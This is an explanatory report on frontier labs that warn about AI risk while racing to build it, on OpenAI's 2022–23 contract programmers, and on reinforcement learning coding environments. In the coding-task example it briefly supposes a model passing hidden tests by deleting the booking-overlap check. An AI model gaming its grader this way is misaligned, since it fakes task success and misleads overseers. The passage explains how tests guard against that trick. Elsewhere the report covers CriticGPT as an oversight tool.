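# AI labs that urge caution while they expand: what they said, what they built and what they paid for

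## Why a lab might warn about AI and still race to build it

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models among the most capable available. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. People who run these companies have warned for years that the technology could end in catastrophe, while the companies have competed to make it more capable and sell more of it. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) reported that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Two months later, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

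People can think AI is dangerous and still have reasons to build it, some of them respectable, so a gap between a lab's warnings and its actions does not by itself show that anyone is lying. Part of the explanation is how the companies earn and spend money.

### What a lab sells and what it owes

A lab sells access to its models. Individuals can pay a fixed monthly subscription, while many businesses pay for metered use, counted in tokens. Tokens are the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Metered use brought in about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion revenue in 2025, compared with $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

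The largest cost is compute, meaning specialised chips, data centres and power. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* points out that a lab has to book much of this years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use. The contracts are often hard to leave. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033 whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can leave only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to repair it. But either side can cancel the SpaceXAI contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

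In November, The Tech Portal put Anthropic's total commitments at about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. Without growth, that would come to about $68 billion over a year, roughly what the company owes its suppliers in that time. Anthropic also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could get through one slow year, but it made these commitments expecting to grow.

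Growth depends on having a better model, because customers can leave. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, but a lab that replaces its models every few weeks will earn mostly from new ones even if no customer ever switches supplier. The slowdown in the third quarter is stronger evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed it largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', though he also mentions claims that it was seasonal.

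Most of the compute therefore goes into making the next model. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Labs first give a model a general round of training, then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen set of examples to improve particular skills or behaviour. They also train models in reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where the model practises tasks and learns from an automatic grader's scores. Much of this material comes from data vendors, firms that recruit people to write, grade or build it. The labs' larger hope is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement.

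### The race as a two-lab game

Suppose two labs each choose between holding back and racing. The numbers below are made up to illustrate how good each outcome is for each lab overall. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 points by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing earns A one more point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 points each, although each would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. This can happen even if neither lab is greedy or insincere.

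Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* and Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* both describe the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma. The idea predates the current alarm. In a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises, each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1 and has an incentive to lower it to improve its chance of finishing first. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a simpler model, in which safe developers pay a cost that unsafe ones don't and also move more slowly.

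Whether the labs are really in this dilemma depends on how dangerous they think racing is. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both cut corners earn 2 each per round, while two careful players earn only 1 each. If there were no danger, mutual racing would be the better outcome. Over the whole game, two careful players expect 59 each, and two careless ones expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so mutual care is better once the chance of disaster passes about 13 percent. That threshold depends on the game's payoffs and is not an estimate of real-world risk. But a lab that privately thought the danger negligible would have no safety reason to want mutual restraint, and its calls for restraint would need some other explanation.

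### Repetition, reputation, rules and shared disaster

The two-by-two table describes a single choice, but labs choose again with every model. Suppose each lab holds back for as long as the other does, and races for ever after a breach. A lab gives the next round a weight of δ, between 0 and 1, relative to the present one. Holding back for ever is then worth 3/(1−δ), and breaking the arrangement is worth 4 + 2δ/(1−δ). Restraint is at least as good if δ is ½ or more, and a moderately patient company could meet that condition. If a breach stays hidden for k rounds, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ ½, so two hidden rounds raise the required δ to about 0.71. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain if outsiders can see a lab's unreleased models.

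Reputation and regulation can change the payoffs. Racing is ahead by exactly one point in each column, so a lab will hold back instead if customers or officials reward caution by more than a point, or if racing carries a penalty of more than a point. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* argues that safety stops being a competitive disadvantage if the same rules apply to every developer. A lab that wants 3 points rather than 2 therefore has a selfish reason to ask for a rule that also binds itself.

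The payoffs change if racing by either lab carries a probability p of a catastrophe that reduces both payoffs to zero. The lone racer then expects 4(1−p), which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once p exceeds one quarter. Above that threshold, mutual restraint is stable, but mutual racing remains stable too, because a lab that stops alone still faces the danger its rival creates and expects 1−p instead of 2(1−p).

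*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance their capability, at a speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Danger begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the effective hazard of racing is below (1−g)(α−β), the firms race, and lasting joint restraint is not an equilibrium when both start with capability equal to the level of safety. If the hazard is above (1−g)α, perpetual racing by both firms is not an equilibrium. Between these two thresholds, the firms can settle into either racing or pacing, the labs' 2026 word for deliberately controlling the speed of frontier development.

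In one example, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9. If the leader slows down and its rival never does, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep the race going.

Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits. A firm that also cared about everyone else's losses would find pacing easier to sustain. This somewhat weakens the excuse "our rivals won't stop" for a leading lab that says the danger is very high and races anyway. The excuse is good when the hazard is in the middle range but poor when it is at the top. It is better for a lab in second place, because the danger in this model depends only on the frontier, so a follower's pause does nothing to reduce it.

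### Five explanations

Labs may sincerely fear AI but race because their rivals do. If so, we would expect them to make conditional promises, ask for rules that bind themselves, and hold back when they would lose little by it or when rivals could verify it. Some individuals have given up money for their views. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September with a warning about extinction, forfeited unvested equity, according to Financial Express, though this is better evidence about him than about Anthropic. The competition explanation is hard to test because it fits any amount of racing as long as one rival keeps going. The most informative cases are therefore those in which a lab could have held back without losing much.

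On a different view, racing is a kind of duty, because if someone will build the technology regardless, it is better for a careful lab to lead than a careless one. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* describes how Anthropic presented its own share offering as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. A lab that believed this should use its lead to test longer than its rivals do and delay releases. If it uses each lead only to gain the next, the belief isn't changing how it behaves. Every lab can also believe that it is the careful one. In the payoff table, this belief raises the value of being the lone racer above 4, which makes the race harder to stop.

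Cynics tend to explain the warnings as marketing. A lab that warns its product might overpower humanity is also claiming that the product is powerful, and the critic Gary Marcus called the labs' talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing" in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*. If this explanation is right, labs should issue warnings when they need money or goodwill, and hold back where a warning would hurt sales. Timing alone proves little, because the two labs release new models every four to six weeks and almost any warning will fall near a launch. Some evidence counts against the marketing explanation. AI stocks fell after the chief executives' September appeals, as Martin notes, and thezvi thought that Anthropic played down the danger in its prospectus, the one document written to sell shares. These objections apply less to marketing aimed at voters.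 In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour.

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of wanting regulation to sideline competitors, and The Irish Times' *'I told you so' will be too late* (2026) lists "a cosy cartel, with captured regulators" among the natural suspicions. A request for regulation cannot confirm this, since a frightened lab in the payoff table would make the same request. The details should show the difference, because a lab seeking capture would support rules that mainly burden smaller or later rivals and lobby against clauses that would bind the lab itself.

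Finally, a lab may drift into this position without anyone deciding on it. It makes a strong promise sincerely when it has little to lose, then weakens it in steps as the business grows, with a sensible reason for each step. This explanation predicts that early statements will be stronger than later ones, and that the people most attached to the early ones will leave. Long compute contracts add to the pressure to weaken promises, as do public shareholders who watch quarterly earnings. Anthropic has some protection from shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that the law requires to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, and its seven founders together control 50.1 percent of the vote. It must still honor its contracts with suppliers.

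Several of these explanations can apply to one company at once. The researcher who writes a warning and the executive who approves the chip purchase may have different reasons.

### Free statements and costly commitments

Labs with different motives can make the same statements, so a statement reveals little about a lab's motives unless the lab stands to lose something by it. A free statement is one the lab can make or abandon without losing anything. A costly commitment is a promise or action that requires the lab to give up money, time or market position. *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, discusses this idea as "costly signals", where the sender suffers political, reputational or monetary losses if it backs down.

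CSET distinguishes four mechanisms. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would embarrass it if broken. Many safety frameworks do this. They are published policies in which labs state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A company can also sink costs at the start, for instance in facilities for testing models. It can take on instalment costs, which fall due later, such as ongoing verification. Or it can accept costs that it may partly recover, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

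The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* argues that labs give up nothing by calling for coordination and that their real commitments are launches and stock market listings. That is slightly too strong, because a public promise can constrain a company, though how much depends on the wording. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive Dario Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He named no threshold, date or outside judge, so it would be hard to show that he had broken the promise. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company had declined to pace the frontier alone. By contrast, Anthropic's contract with Google commits it to expansion and specifies a sum, a term and narrow grounds for exit. Anthropic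 also disclosed, according to The Indian Express, that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, and a delay like that does mean giving something up.

Spending on safety work does not prove a lab's motive. The lab may be paying for it because customers demand it, and a sum that would strain a start-up is trivial to a company with $131.8 billion in hand.

### What to ask of each case

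An analyst should start with the company's exact words, including any conditions, because "we will pause" and "we will pause if our rivals do" are different promises. The next step is to establish what the company did and when. The analyst should then ask who gained from the words and who gained from the conduct, who may be different people, and what each cost the company relative to its size at the time. The question of which explanation fits should come last, and an explanation should get credit only for predicting something that the other explanations did not.

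## The programmers OpenAI hired to teach its models to code, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. On 27 January 2023, Albergotti and Matsakis (2023) reported for the news site Semafor, in *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete*, that the company had brought on roughly 1,000 remote contractors over the previous six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe. About 60 percent of them labelled data, which Semafor described as creating large sets of images, audio clips and other material for training AI. The other 40 percent, about 400 people, were programmers who produced examples from which OpenAI's models could learn software engineering.

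OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently put its headcount at 375, apparently without counting contractors, so the company had more programmers on contract than employees. Semafor did not report how many hours the contractors worked or what they earned.

The most detailed account came from a software developer in South America who had taken an unpaid five-hour coding test for OpenAI. In the assignments, he had to explain in written English how he would approach a coding problem and then provide a solution. If he found a bug, OpenAI wanted him to write down what was wrong and how to correct it, instead of just fixing it. He guessed that the company wanted examples in which a person gives "a step-by-step layout of their thought-process".

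OpenAI had neither hired nor rejected him when he spoke to Semafor, so he was describing an entrance test. The paid work was probably similar, since there is little point in testing people on something else, but nobody has confirmed it. The headcount figures come from unnamed "people familiar with the matter", and OpenAI declined to comment on its hiring. Other outlets repeated the story the same day without adding evidence. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hired 1,000 contractors to improve its AI models' coding capabilities* (2023) relied on Semafor throughout, and its headline described all 1,000 people as working on coding, although Semafor had reported that only 400 were.

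### Why public code was not enough

OpenAI already had a coding model, Codex, which it had launched in August 2021. A version of Codex powered Copilot, a tool that completes lines of code for programmers and belongs to GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing software. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI made Codex. The researchers gathered code from 54 million public GitHub projects, filtered it down to 159 gigabytes in the programming language Python, and trained models from the GPT-3 family on it. They then wrote 164 new problems with automatic tests, because GitHub already contains the answers to many published ones. The largest Codex model solved 28.8 percent of the new problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none.

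Much of what people store on GitHub, such as configuration files, scripts and data, has little to do with answering a request for a program. Chen and colleagues suspected that this mismatch lowered the score, so they built a smaller collection that looked more like the task. It had about 10,000 problems from programming contests and interview-practice sites, and about 40,000 more made from open-source functions whose inputs and outputs they could record. Codex tried each problem 100 times, and they discarded the ones it never solved, judging them either ambiguous or too hard.

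Further training on this collection raised the score from 28.8 to 37.7 percent, or about 15 more problems out of 164. It used fewer than 10 billion tokens, compared with 100 billion for the main round of training on code. Per token, well-chosen examples helped far more than additional code from GitHub. They were also harder to find. Millions of functions were candidates in principle, but the recording method worked on only some of them, so the researchers stopped at about 40,000.

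Public code has other gaps that a hired programmer could fill. People usually publish the finished function and leave out how they arrived at it. The descriptions they attach can be poor, and when Chen and colleagues trained a model to write descriptions from code, it produced lines such as "I just found this function online". Codex also had trouble with requests that involved several steps, and each simple operation added cut its success rate by a factor of two or three.

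Codex also wrote worse code than it was capable of when the code in its prompt contained subtle mistakes, even if the prompt told it to write correct code. The gap grew with the size of the model. Chen and colleagues explain that a model trained to predict the next token produces whatever most resembles its training material. Training on examples in which someone finds, explains and fixes a mistake would plausibly help. OpenAI has not said that it hired programmers for these reasons, but they match what the developer said the company asked for.

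### What fine-tuning does with one record

The record below is invented. It has the parts that the South American developer described.

```
PROBLEM
A shop keeps a list of its daily takings, with None for days it was
closed. Write a function that returns the average takings on the days
it was open.
```

Closed days should not count as zero, so the average includes only the entries that are numbers. It is their sum divided by how many there are. If the shop never opened, there is nothing to average, so the result is None.

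SOLUTION
def average_takings(days):
    open_days = [d for d in days if d is not None]
    if not open_days:
        return None
    return sum(open_days) / len(open_days)

BUG NOTE
My first version divided by len(days). For [100, None, 200] it gave
100 when the answer is 150, because the closed day was still in the
count. Divide by len(open_days).
```

The lab starts with a model that can already continue a piece of text. It splits the record into a prompt, which is the problem, and a target, which is the explanation followed by the solution. The model then works through the target one token at a time and gives a probability to each token, based on the prompt and the part of the target before it. The training program scores these predictions with a loss:

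L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the token at position t of the target. The loss is larger when the model gives the right token a low probability. The prompt's tokens don't count towards the loss, because the lab wants the model to answer problems, not write them. Chen and colleagues used this loss on the curated problems left after filtering, although their targets contained only code.

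Suppose the model has reached the last line of the solution and must predict what follows `sum(open_days) / len(`. It gives `days` a probability of 0.6 and the correct `open_days` only 0.3. (Real systems may split these names into several tokens.) The loss at that point is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss. If the probability of `open_days` rises to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.69. A single record changes the weights very little, but the lab repeats this over thousands of records. It hopes the model will learn the underlying principle, in this case dividing by the number of things actually counted, and apply it to new problems.

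The explanation comes before the code because the model writes from left to right. Once it has written that closed days should not count, it uses that sentence to predict the code, and `open_days` becomes more likely to come next. The bug note can become a second example, with the faulty function as the prompt and the note and fix as the target.

Labs can also have people compare answers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. They trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers the contractors would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to push the main model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. Someone who can't program can't reliably rank answers that contain code. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their contractors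 to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for, so a lab that wanted rankings of difficult code would have had to hire programmers.

### Turing, Google and OpenAI's own papers

Eighteen months after the first story, Jonathan Siddharth, the chief executive of Turing, gave Semafor a related account in an interview (Albergotti, 2024, *Inside the human data provider for every major AI firm*). Turing supplies software engineers on contract, and Siddharth went to OpenAI's office in early 2022 expecting to offer it engineers. But the researchers he met wanted data for OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, and asked whether he could assemble programmers to produce it by completing specific software tasks. Siddharth recalled "a crazy high spike" in how much data they wanted and how quickly they wanted it.

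According to Albergotti, OpenAI had found that adding code to the training data improved GPT-3's general reasoning. If so, OpenAI hired the programmers to improve its main models as well as its coding product. An unnamed former OpenAI employee said that Turing's work played an important part in the leap in performance that the public saw in ChatGPT. Turing's company history, *The Turing Story*, states that OpenAI came to it in 2022 for coding data for ChatGPT. Turing has an obvious interest in this story, having since sold similar services to nearly every major lab.

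Siddharth's account makes Semafor's 2023 report more believable, because it shows OpenAI seeking the same kind of material on a large scale shortly beforehand. It does not establish that Turing supplied the 400 programmers, since neither article says so and the descriptions of the workers differ somewhat. Albergotti and Matsakis wrote that such contractors were typically not computer science graduates and wrote basic code, while Turing specialised in finding high-quality engineers. OpenAI may have used several suppliers.

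*The Startup Fueling OpenAI and Anthropic's Coding Race*, published by The Information, reports that several of Google's AI managers met Siddharth one autumn and asked whether his programmers could improve Google's models at coding, and whether that would take 500, 800 or 1,000 people. They were in a hurry because they had learned that OpenAI had been using Turing's coders for more than a year to check and improve its models' coding, and they knew that many of ChatGPT's paying customers were software engineers. OpenAI first approached Turing in early 2022, so the meeting took place in autumn 2023 at the earliest. The account comes from one unnamed person who heard the discussion.

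OpenAI's research papers show that it hired contractors to produce training data, but they don't confirm the 2022 hiring of programmers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) thanks the contractors by name for data that was "essential for training the models". Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 people through the freelance site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI, and selected them partly for their ability to spot harmful output. They did not describe these people as programmers, and very little of the data was code.

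*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes paid programmers from the pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. OpenAI paid them to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and to explain each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing a colleague's work. The researchers used most of these examples to train CriticGPT, a model that finds faults in other models' code, and kept some to test it. When contractors compared criticisms of errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, they preferred the model's criticism to a human's in 63 percent of cases.

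The researchers wanted tools for oversight because they expected that people would eventually be unable to judge the work of more capable models unaided. But the explained bug is almost the same product as the bug note in Semafor's story, and a lab could use it to train a model that writes code or one that checks code. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that contractors had rated "flawless", so a tool for oversight could improve the commercial model too. It would therefore be wrong to count every hour of paid programming as work on capability.

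### How much the evidence supports

| Claim | Who vouches for it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pays outsiders to write and judge training data | OpenAI's researchers, in papers from 2020, 2022 and 2024 | Documented |
| OpenAI asked Turing in early 2022 for programmers' work to train GPT-4 | Turing's chief executive, by name | Good for the request, weaker for its importance |
| About 1,000 contractors in six months, some 400 of them programmers | Unnamed people who spoke to Semafor | Plausible but unconfirmed |
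| OpenAI tested applicants on explanations and descriptions of bugs | One unnamed developer | A single first-hand account |
| The paid work had the same format as the test | Nobody | A reasonable inference |
| Turing supplied the 400 programmers | Nobody | A guess from the timing |
| The programmers' data greatly improved ChatGPT or GPT-4 | One unnamed former employee and Turing | No published measurement |

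The last claim matters most for judging how much the hiring sped up AI. To measure the effect, OpenAI would have to compare two models that differed only in whether they were trained on the programmers' work, and it has not published such a comparison. The closest evidence is the nine-point gain that Chen and colleagues got from curated problems in 2021, with a much weaker model and without explanations.

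The commercial return is equally hard to isolate. Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati wrote in *OpenAI, in Duel With Anthropic, Doubles Down on AI That Writes Software* that ChatGPT became a multibillion-dollar business in large part because programmers use it. OpenAI plainly gained from being good at code, but nobody outside the company can say how much of that gain came from these contractors' work.

### What OpenAI was saying at the time

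The day before Semafor's story, Fortune quoted Altman as saying that if AI went badly it would be "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both…*).

Four weeks later, on 24 February, OpenAI set out its position at length in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company wrote that some people thought the risks of AGI were fictitious, but "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". It also said it was becoming "increasingly cautious with the creation and deployment of our models" as they came closer to AGI.

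OpenAI thought stopping AGI's development forever was neither possible nor desirable, because the benefits could be so great. It planned to release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each. It reasoned that a lab can't foresee everything that will go wrong, so it is better to make mistakes with weak systems than to have only one chance with a strong one. Gradual release would also give the public, governments and other institutions time to see what AI does and write rules for it while the stakes were relatively low. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, for instance because deployment was accelerating an unsafe race.

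Chen and colleagues built Codex, tested it, and found that it produced worse code after buggy prompts and that the problem grew as models got larger. Reasoning alone might have suggested the problem but could not have measured it. OpenAI made a similar point when it wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, though it added that safety should advance faster relative to capability than it had been.

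The company also described commitments that could cost it money. It had capped investors' returns, and its governing nonprofit could override commercial interests and even cancel obligations to shareholders if safety required it. Its proposals for outside checks were less firm. OpenAI thought labs like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that the most advanced ones might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models.

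### The oil company comparison

Scott Alexander responded in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to imagine that ExxonMobil had published an excellent statement on climate change. In this scenario, the company has listened to environmentalists and promises to do everything they want once climate change starts to be a real threat, but it will go on selling oil until then. Alexander thought OpenAI's statement was good in the same way but had the same flaw, because OpenAI neither apologised for its past conduct nor planned to change its present conduct.

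Alexander acknowledged that each additional bit of warming does harm, whereas a chatbot may be harmless and AI may become dangerous only past some point. He answered that building harmless chatbots still shortens the time researchers have to learn to control superintelligence. After the recent advances, forecasters on the site Metaculus moved their date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would cut that time from twenty years to eight. Alexander thought they had probably overreacted. The change in forecasts also doesn't show how much of the acceleration OpenAI caused, though his argument requires only that it caused some.

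Alexander also pointed out that OpenAI's own case for gradual deployment supports a slower programme than the one it was following. A company that wanted the public to adapt to each system would release the next one only after people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from the last. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and was preparing GPT-4.

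This objection applies more strongly to hiring the programmers than to releasing ChatGPT. Gradual deployment is a reason to release a system the lab already has. When the lab hires 400 people to make the next system better at programming, the public learns nothing until it releases the result. To justify the hiring on safety grounds, OpenAI would need to argue that reaching more capable models sooner itself helps safety.

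Alexander reconstructed three arguments of that kind, while noting that he was guessing at OpenAI's reasoning. The first is that a careful lab that leads now can slow down later, when there are dangerous systems to study and extra time is more useful. The second is that if researchers use up the easy improvements now, later progress will depend on buying more computers, which is slow and conspicuous. The third is that if a fairly weak AI does something frightening early enough, governments and labs may respond in time. Better training data is arguably one of those easy improvements, so the second argument could also apply to hiring the programmers.

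He was sceptical of all three. They work only if losing time now gains time later, and if companies and governments behave well when that moment comes. The leads he could see hadn't lasted. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and then Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. The same pattern appeared after he wrote, when hired programmers gave OpenAI an advantage for perhaps two years before Google, a larger company, tried to buy the same thing from the same supplier, Turing. On this evidence, the hiring seems to have sped up the field without giving OpenAI a lead it could later have used to be cautious.

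### Whether the hiring contradicted the words

OpenAI broke no promise by hiring the 400 programmers. It began hiring months before it published its statement, and it never said there that it would stop improving its models. It said that safety and capability often have to advance together, so a careful reader would have had no reason to feel deceived by the hiring.

Three passages do conflict somewhat with the hiring. One is OpenAI's claim that it was becoming more cautious in the "creation" of its models as well as their deployment, since a large, fast effort to collect training data is part of creating a model. But OpenAI did not say what it meant, and caution in creation could mean more testing during development.

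OpenAI also hoped that safety would gain on capability, but it offered no way to measure either, and its own practice makes them hard to separate. It cited its shift from GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as progress in making models do what people intend. InstructGPT is the model that Ouyang and colleagues trained with their 40 contractors. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The extra training for the full-sized version took less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3. This was real research on getting a model to follow instructions, and it was also a very cheap way to make a product people would pay for. Because OpenAI can count the same contractors' work as both safety and capability, it can always report that safety is doing well.

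In the third passage, OpenAI warned that an AI that could accelerate its own progress might bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and said that a slower transition would be easier to make safe. AI researchers spend much of their time writing software, so teaching models to program is one of the more direct routes to that kind of acceleration. In 2022 the models were far from being able to speed up their own development, and the developer's test involved ordinary problems. Still, if OpenAI believed its warning, it was strange to push programming harder than any other skill without mentioning the connection.

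Competition explains Google's conduct in this episode better than OpenAI's. Google was reacting to what a rival had already done, whereas OpenAI moved first, while it was ahead in coding. *Inside OpenAI's Race to Catch Up to Claude Code* (Zeff, 2026) describes how OpenAI held an early lead with Codex and Copilot, then concentrated on GPT-4 and ChatGPT instead of a dedicated coding product, which let Anthropic get ahead. OpenAI may have expected Google to catch up, but in early 2022 no rival coding model obliged it to order programmers' work on that scale.

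Alexander quotes the writer Brian Chau, who applied the marketing explanation to OpenAI. The episode gives that explanation little support. OpenAI could have used the hired programmers to advertise the power of its next model, but it declined to talk about them. Its silence is only weak evidence against the explanation, because companies usually keep their suppliers and methods secret from competitors.

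OpenAI seems to have changed how it describes its past. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, an earlier language model, over fears of misuse. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company later called this "outsized caution" and attributed it to its old belief that AGI would arrive as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disputed that, arguing that the staged release of GPT-2 was already an example of learning gradually from deployment. If he is right, gradual deployment originally included holding a model back for a while, and OpenAI later used the same name for a faster practice.

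The simplest reading of 2022 and 2023 is that OpenAI was building the best model it could and believed, or found it easy to believe, that this was compatible with safety. The statement allowed almost anything the company was likely to do in the next few years, so it can't show how sincere that belief was. Alexander still welcomed the statement, but he asked for firmer commitments. OpenAI's charter, for example, promised that the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. He wanted to know who would decide whether the chance was better than even and what counted as AGI, and which projects would qualify.

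## The market in coding tasks and recorded work since 2023

The programmers OpenAI hired in 2022 and 2023 wrote explanations and solutions for its models to imitate. This method was slow to expand because a person had to write every answer. Labs have since moved much of their buying to reinforcement learning environments, in which a person supplies a problem and an automatic way to check answers, and the model looks for a solution by trial and error.

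Barber and Denain consulted 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs, nine in calls and nine in writing, for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They trace the present wave to OpenAI's o1, which the company trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, credit this kind of training with most of OpenAI's recent progress. By their account, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months the gains came only from what it did after the general round of training. If they are right, the supply of good tasks has limited how fast the models improve. Labs could take the text for general training from the internet, but they have to build most tasks from scratch.

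Labs still use written examples. When a model solves a task, the lab can save the transcript and use it for fine-tuning, much as it once used a programmer's solution. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the leaders tend to prefer this approach because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run.

### One coding task from start to finish

An environment consists of the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the surroundings that determine their effects. A task consists of a prompt and a grader. For coding, the environment usually contains a repository, which is a software project's files and the record of past changes to them.

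In an invented example, a vendor finds an open-source program for booking meeting rooms. A user had reported that the program refused a booking from 3 to 4 p.m. because another booking ended at 3, and a programmer had fixed the fault and added tests. The vendor rewinds the repository to just before the fix, gives the model the user's report as its prompt, and hides the tests.

There are two kinds of tests. The first kind failed before the fix and should pass after it, such as a test that bookings from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 both succeed. The second kind already passed and must still pass, such as a test that a booking from 2:30 to 3:30 is refused when 2 to 3 is already booked. Without the second kind, a model could pass the tests by deleting the check for overlapping bookings.

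The lab runs the model on the task many times, say 64. In each attempt the model reads files, edits them, runs commands and eventually stops. The grader runs the hidden tests and gives a score of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Suppose 16 attempts pass. A common training method called GRPO compares the attempts with one another and turns each score r into an advantage:

A = (r − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

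The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.58. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. Over thousands of tasks, the model learns approaches that tend to produce working code.

If all 64 attempts fail, or all 64 pass, every advantage is zero and the lab has wasted the computing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that solves a task 2 percent of the time has about a 73 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. A lab might also discard a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time. Tasks therefore become less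 useful for training as the model improves, and the lab has to buy or build harder ones.

Much of the work of building coding tasks can be automated. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public collection that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 GitHub projects. SWE-rebench kept changes that resolved a clearly described problem and came with tests, used a language model to write the installation instructions, and ran the tests before and after each change. This left 21,336 tasks, less than 5 percent of the original number. SWE-smith, another collection, got more tasks from each project by putting new bugs into working code and keeping those that broke at least one test.

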